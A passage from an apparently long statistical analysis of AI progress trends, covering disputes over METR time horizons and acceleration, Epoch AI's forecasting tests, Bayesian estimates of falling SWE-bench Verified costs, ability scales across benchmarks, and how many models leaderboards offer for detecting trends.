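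Most of the other replies concerned the claim that METR's horizons at 80% success were about ten times too long. METR's side answered that its method already allows for some of the variation between tasks of the same length, and the author withdrew the statement that it does not. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty. This dispute hardly bears on acceleration, because such a correction moves the whole curve down and, by the author's estimate, delays the forecasts by no more than about a year.

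### Predicting later models from earlier ones

Epoch AI used a different test in its April 2026 study, where it found acceleration on three of four measures, including METR's time horizons. It fitted eight curves to the models released up to a given date and used each curve to predict the performance of later models. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by the size of their errors when predicting up to six months ahead.

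The reanalysis compared its curves by leaving out one observation at a time. Most of those observations lie between others, where a gentle bend and a straight line predict nearly the same value. Epoch AI's design tests the curves just beyond the end of the data, where they differ. If progress speeds up, a straight line fitted to earlier models will repeatedly give predictions that are too low for later ones.

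Epoch AI also included the kind of curve that the reanalysis left out. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best across the three measures. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well, so both studies show that the data can't determine the shape of the acceleration. Epoch AI tested whether the pace had been constant since 2023, while the reanalysis mainly used data that began around the time of the kink and tested whether growth was still accelerating after it.

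The three measures are not fully independent, because they largely cover the same models and all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The two-line curve also has an advantage, because Epoch AI could separate reasoning models from others after people had noticed the jump. Still, the researchers reached the same broad conclusion when they repeated the analysis with four ways of selecting models.

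On the fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. This is weak evidence that progress there was steady, because the data included only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which Epoch AI acknowledges left little power to detect a break. Epoch AI also suggests that progress on WeirdML could really have been steadier because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

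### A jump or a steeper slope

Even when later models are clearly above the old trend, the cause may be a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, rather than a faster pace. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds a fixed amount, while the effect of a faster pace keeps growing. If the change comes three quarters of the way through the period, allowing for a jump raises the number of models needed from 38 times to 66 times the number needed for a steady trend.

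A dispute about Anthropic's models in November 2026 depended on this question. METR measured them on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold estimate, while other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The choice of method therefore mattered at least as much as the uncertainty the published interval covered. METR also noted that Anthropic's comparatively slow progress in earlier years could have raised the estimate.

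Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the results from public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, which is larger than its predecessors, with no other change of pace. Mowshowitz argues that the results from Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted new lines to the same points and agreed that a jump alone was not enough, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data well.

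Counting each unreleased model separately may overstate the evidence they add. Two of them have the same dates as public models and score within two points of them, and dprkay takes each to be a different version of the same underlying model as its public counterpart. If so, they are nearly repeat entries. Outsiders can't investigate much further because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

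## What can narrow the interval besides evaluating many more models?

An analyst can narrow the interval by combining the SWE-bench Verified data with results from other benchmarks, or by getting more information from each evaluation. Combining benchmarks can narrow the interval enough to rule out a constant price, but only if the analyst assumes that doing software work gets cheaper at roughly the same rate as answering exam questions.

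### Combining the estimate with other benchmarks

Bayesian statistics makes such an assumption explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, a range of rates that seem plausible before looking at the SWE-bench Verified data, and then combines it with those data. If both are bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is a weighted average, and each weight w is 1 divided by the squared standard error:

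combined estimate = (w₁ × data + w₂ × prior mean) / (w₁ + w₂)

combined standard deviation = 1 / √(w₁ + w₂)

We can base the prior on the two exams that Gundlach and colleagues studied. Prices fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, which are 1.67 and 2.46 in natural logarithms. The average of these logarithms is 2.06, which corresponds to a 7.8-fold fall a year. We set the prior's standard deviation to 0.7, which combines a standard error of 0.33 in that average with an allowance of about 0.6 for true differences between benchmarks. The 0.6 is a judgement, because two benchmarks are too few to estimate such differences.

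The SWE-bench Verified estimate of 1.54 has a standard error of 1.06, so its weight is 1/1.06², or 0.89. The prior's weight is 1/0.7², or 2.04. The combined estimate is (0.89 × 1.54 + 2.04 × 2.06) / 2.93 = 1.90, with a standard deviation of 0.58. This means that prices fall 6.7-fold per year. If the prior is right, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is between 2.6-fold and 18-fold.

A sceptic might instead use a prior centred on no change, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the results under both priors and under a version of the exam prior with twice the spread.

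| Prior | 90% range of the prior alone | Combined estimate | Combined 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.7 | 0.8 to 27 |
| Exams (mean 2.06, SD 0.7) | 2.5 to 25 | 6.7 | 2.6 to 18 |
| Exams, wider (mean 2.06, SD 1.4) | 0.8 to 78 | 5.6 | 1.4 to 23 |
| No change (mean 0, SD 1) | 0.2 to 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 to 7 |

(The first row is narrower than the published interval because these calculations treat the standard error as exactly known.)

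The combined range of 2.6 to 18 mostly reflects how the price of exam questions changed, because the exam prior has 70% of the weight, as much as 30 extra SWE-bench Verified data points would have. The actual SWE-bench Verified data hardly move the prior's lower end. Even if they had shown an exactly constant price, the combined range would have been 1.6 to 11, which still excludes 1.

The exam results are also less independent than the calculation assumes. The three benchmarks share many models and the same price records, so an error in a model's token price affects all three. The Pareto filter, which can create a price decline, also affected all three estimates, and combining them does not remove that bias. Without the filter, the same calculation gives a 3.2-fold fall, with a range from 1.3 to 7.7. Using the wider spread as well gives a range from 0.7 to 7, which again includes a constant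 price.

### Should software work get cheaper as fast as exams?

The main reason to expect similar rates is that token prices affect every task. Cheaper chips, more efficient models and competition between providers lower the price of a token, whether a model uses it to answer a chemistry question or fix a Django bug. The SWE-bench Verified estimate is also close to the one for GPQA-Diamond, but its standard error is so large that this could easily be a coincidence.

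But the cost of a run also depends on how many tokens the agent uses, which can rise or fall as models improve. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including code generation and work by agents. On the same query, one model could use ten times as many thinking tokens as another, or take ten times as many turns. An exam question has only one turn, so exam prices don't reflect changes in the number of turns.

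Rates also differ among non-software benchmarks, such as mathematics and games. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls fastest soon after a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Many of the SWE-bench Verified scores in the MIT data were new at the time, so by this pattern their price should have fallen very quickly. But the upper end of the MIT study's interval is 32-fold a year, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 75-fold.

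Cheaper tokens lower the cost of any task, so a prior centred on some fall in price is reasonable. But the evidence supports a wide prior better than a narrow one, and with a wide prior the answer depends on whether the analyst uses the Pareto filter.

### How later studies handled the missing software estimate

Most studies from the second half of 2026 lacked a price trend for software. This gap matters for *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which examines whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate without more chips or researchers. In Tadepalli's model, such acceleration requires the efficiency of running AI to improve faster than research staff grows, which means at least 2.4-fold a year at the paper's central values.

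Tadepalli's main estimate of that efficiency comes from the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score among open-weight models, which fell 3.2-fold a year after removing hardware gains (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Tadepalli gave this estimate half the weight and divided the rest among three estimates of how fast training became more efficient. The average was a 2.5-fold gain a year, barely above the 2.4 required. The acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations, and uncertainty about this rate accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

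The 3.2 matches the filtered GPQA-Diamond estimate for open-weight models, 4.6, after dividing by the hardware factor of 1.43. Using the unfiltered estimate of 1.2 instead would give 0.85 after the same adjustment, a slight loss of efficiency, and would lower the weighted average to 1.3-fold a year, well below 2.4. The filtered figure is easier to defend here than in a test of whether typical prices fell, because a developer automating research would presumably run the most efficient models available. Using SWE-bench Verified would not have resolved the question, since its interval after removing hardware gains runs from 0.48 to 22.5.

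Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, set out in full in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), has no software component either. The summary by Roodman and Bye gives no interval for the rate and no count of models. Zhu counts 87 models on the cost frontier in the data released with the estimate, compared with 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the 87 provide no evidence about the price of fixing bugs.

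Zhu's own index covers code along with other text. In its November 2026 revision, Zhu estimates that the price of a token, at constant model quality, falls each year by 0.51 on the logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or 40%. (The earlier figure of 0.73 includes August 2026, which Zhu now leaves out because that month's prices came from a different source.) Zhu also concludes that the data do not establish a decline in the price of a completed task.

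If we centre a prior with a standard deviation of 0.7 on each study's rate, Roodman's 13-fold rate gives a combined range of 3.6 to 25 for SWE-bench Verified. Zhu's rate gives 0.9 to 6, which includes 1, a constant price. The rates differ because Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score, while Zhu tracks the listed token prices of all available models. An analyst has to decide which measure is closer to the cost of a run on SWE-bench Verified, and the 13 data points are too few to help much.

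### Placing models on one scale

Benchmarks can also share information about ability. Many models have taken some tests but not SWE-bench Verified, and an item response model, a method from educational testing, can place them on the same scale as those that have. Epoch AI used this form for its mathematics index:

P(correct) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve for time horizons, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The same equation can describe whole benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 1. A model that scores 73% on the easier one has an ability of 1, so its expected score on the harder one is 50%. A second model, evaluated only on the harder benchmark, would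 also get an ability of 1 if it scored 50%, so the two models can be compared without a shared benchmark. To estimate the difficulties, the analyst needs some models that were evaluated on both.

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to many benchmarks. For each one, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's index value to its expected score. The index can track progress for longer than any single benchmark because it can rely on newer, harder benchmarks as scores on the older ones approach 100%.

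The gain for a software trend depends on how closely software scores follow general ability. Suppose 19 models have a SWE-bench Verified score and 66 more have only an index value. If ρ is the correlation between the two measures after removing their trends over time, the 85 models together are worth approximately this many models with software scores:

n = 1 / ( (1 − ρ²)/19 + ρ²/85 )

They are worth 51 if the correlation is 0.9, which is enough to detect a rise of 1 logit a year, but only 24 if it is 0.5. The formula also assumes that the untested models relate to the index in the same way as the tested ones. That assumption would fail if testers mainly chose models built for coding.

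Some evidence suggests that software ability does not closely follow other abilities. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single ability with four. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, helps define an axis of "agentic capabilities", while GPQA belongs to an axis of scientific knowledge. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. A single index treats a model that is unusually good at fixing bugs as an average model with a lucky score, which removes the differences a software trend is supposed to measure.

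Splitting ability into four axes requires more data than exist. Only 6% of possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and repeated runs of the four-axis model at first produced different sets of axes. The runs agreed only after the model's creators added assumptions, including a mild expectation that each release in a model family improves on the last. That expectation is sensible for estimating a new model's ability, but it would be circular in a test of whether models improved at all.

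Errors in the scale also affect a price trend more than a ranking. Zhu estimated the abilities of 782 models from 64 benchmarks. Ten of these benchmarks linked older models to newer ones, and Zhu then removed the six of those ten that showed signs of contamination. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the estimated annual fall in price shrank from 0.51 to 0.34 on the logarithmic scale, and from 0.89 to 0.38 when Zhu treated each ability as exactly known. Removing the benchmarks changed the distances between models, and a price index depends on those distances because it puts a value on each improvement.

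A score of 100% causes a similar problem because its logit is infinite, so the analyst has to replace it with a lower score. Using 99.9% gives a logit of 6.9, while 99% gives 4.6. Epoch AI moved its index to a Bayesian model in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry 2026, with Emilia Álvarez) states that the new model gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Within two weeks, *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H 2026) reported that the new index depends on the replacement value. Zhu's price trend was less sensitive, changing only from 0.50 to 0.49 when Zhu moved the replacement value halfway to 100%.

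### Retesting a few old models

When a tester changes its scaffold, rerunning a few old models is often enough to keep a long series of earlier scores comparable with new ones. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro with two scaffolds, and the models scored 4, 12 and 15 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with a plain command line. The standard deviation of those gains is 5.5 points, so the average gain across four retested models would have a standard error of about 2.8 points.

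In the earlier example of five models over two years, where a new scaffold affected the last two scores, an error of that size in the correction would by itself give the slope a standard error of only 1.7 points a year, raising the total standard error from 6.4 to 6.6. Without any retests, the total would double.

A retest also records how many tokens the old model uses with the new scaffold. Multiplying these token counts by the model's prices at release gives a cost comparable with newer models' costs. The resulting trend leaves out any savings from better scaffolds, because every model now has the same one. Buyers in 2024 could not have used that scaffold, so the trend measures progress in models rather than the full change in what buyers paid.

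### Fewer tasks and more models

Testing each model on fewer tasks frees money for more models. At 500 tasks each, the 21 points in the MIT data would take 10,500 attempts, enough to test 210 models on 50 tasks each. Scores near 60% would have a standard error of 6.9 percentage points instead of 2.2, but this would increase the total variance by only about 7%, because most of the scatter comes from differences between models. With the same spread of dates, the standard error of the trend in scores would fall from 0.50 to about 0.16 logits a year.

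Fewer than 210 suitable models exist, but testing all 85 on the Vals AI leaderboard would take only 4,250 attempts and reduce the standard error to about 0.26. Costs may fall less than the number of attempts, since some agents are expensive even on a short test. Princeton HAL lists a run of Claude Opus 4.1 on *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random set of 50 of the tasks, at $1,600, or $32 a task. That figure omits discounts for cached tokens, so the real bill may have been much lower.

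Small random subsets work badly for agents that score near 100%. An agent that solves 97% of the 500 tasks fails 15 of them, and a random subset of 50 would miss all 15 about one time in five. The agent would then score 100%, which has no logit. For the newest models, a better subset would consist of tasks that agents sometimes fail, with the same tasks used for every model.

### Publishing token counts and dated prices

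Better records would have enlarged the MIT sample without more testing, because every model in it needed a matching price. List prices alone are not enough, since Zou found that in 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80% below GPT-5.4's but cost 38% more across all tasks, so it must have used roughly seven times as many tokens, weighted by price.

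Token counts without dates cause problems too. Zhu's estimates of the price per completed task use counts that Artificial Analysis measured in July or August 2026, and two thirds of the observations apply those counts to earlier months. If a provider had changed a model or its default settings in the meantime, the estimates would not reflect the change. Prices are also ambiguous unless the seller is named. For example, one model in Zhu's data had three different prices at its release.

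A useful record would give the score, the scaffold version, the date of the run, the number of new input, cached input and output tokens, and the provider's price for each type of token on that date. Anyone could then recalculate the cost with another date's prices. Such records would let analysts combine runs from several testers, but they would not remove the real cost differences between agents, which are the main source of scatter.

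### How many models do the leaderboards offer?

Detecting a rise of 1 logit a year requires about 33 models, and detecting a 4.7-fold yearly fall in price without the Pareto filter requires about 39 data points, according to the previous calculations. The table compares these requirements with the data available from several sources.

| Source | Different models | Publishes costs? | Enough for 1 logit a year? | Enough for a 4.7-fold fall? |
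|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT data | 19 | Yes | No | No |
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified | 85 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Princeton HAL, 50-task subset | 12 | Yes, without cache discounts | No | No |
| CAIS, tables for SWE-Bench Pro | 5 | No | No | No |

Vals AI is the only one of the four with enough models. If its 88 entries had the same scatter and distribution of dates as the MIT data, the standard error of the price trend would be about 0.41, small enough to detect a fall of 2.8-fold a year or faster. This also assumes that the listed costs reflect prices near each model's release and that the models are independent, so the smallest detectable fall is probably somewhat larger. Analyzing these data would be the cheapest way to improve on the MIT estimate because it requires no new runs.

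HAL has 33 rows, but they come from only 12 models, run at different reasoning settings and with two scaffolds. The scaffolds affect scores too much for all the rows to go into one trend. In one row, o3 solved 46% of the tasks for $483, and in another it solved none for $586. All 12 models also came out between January and October 2025. A score trend fitted to 12 models spread evenly over nine months would have a standard error of about 1.3 logits a year, more than twice that of the MIT data.

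CAIS tests every model with the same command-line scaffold, which removes one source of scatter. Its charts go back to GPT-4o, but it tabulates scores only for three sizes of GPT-5.4 and two versions of Claude Opus. These models are too few and too closely related to estimate a trend.

The "bash-only" leaderboard on SWE-bench's website compares models using a single scaffold, but scores from its two major versions aren't directly comparable. Version 2 changed how models issue commands, and the testers also stopped setting the temperature to zero. A trend can therefore include only models tested with the same version, unless enough models were tested with both.

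### Why a new benchmark restarts the count

Developers are moving to harder benchmarks, and scores on the old benchmark can't be used to estimate a trend on the new one. A score of 60% reflects a different level of ability on each. Even changes in logits aren't comparable, because the same gain in ability raises the score by twice as many logits on a benchmark with twice the discrimination.

Testers can run old models on the new benchmark to get data for earlier dates. Otherwise they have to wait for new models, and at the release rate in the MIT data it would take 21 months to detect a rise of 1 logit a year and about 29 months to detect a 4.7-fold fall in price. Few coding benchmarks now stay in use that long. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page already lists FrontierCode 1.1 as a legacy test, although Cognition released the first version only in June 2026. The page also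 lists an earlier version of Terminal-Bench as legacy, and its current coding tests are FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Models tested on both versions could link the two series, but the link is good only if those models span a wide range of scores. The six with published scores on both FrontierCode 1.1 and 2.0 scored within 8 points of one another on 1.1, so they are very little help in estimating how a score of 20% or 80% would translate. Running older and weaker models on the new version would improve the link and extend the trend backwards, if their developers still offer them.
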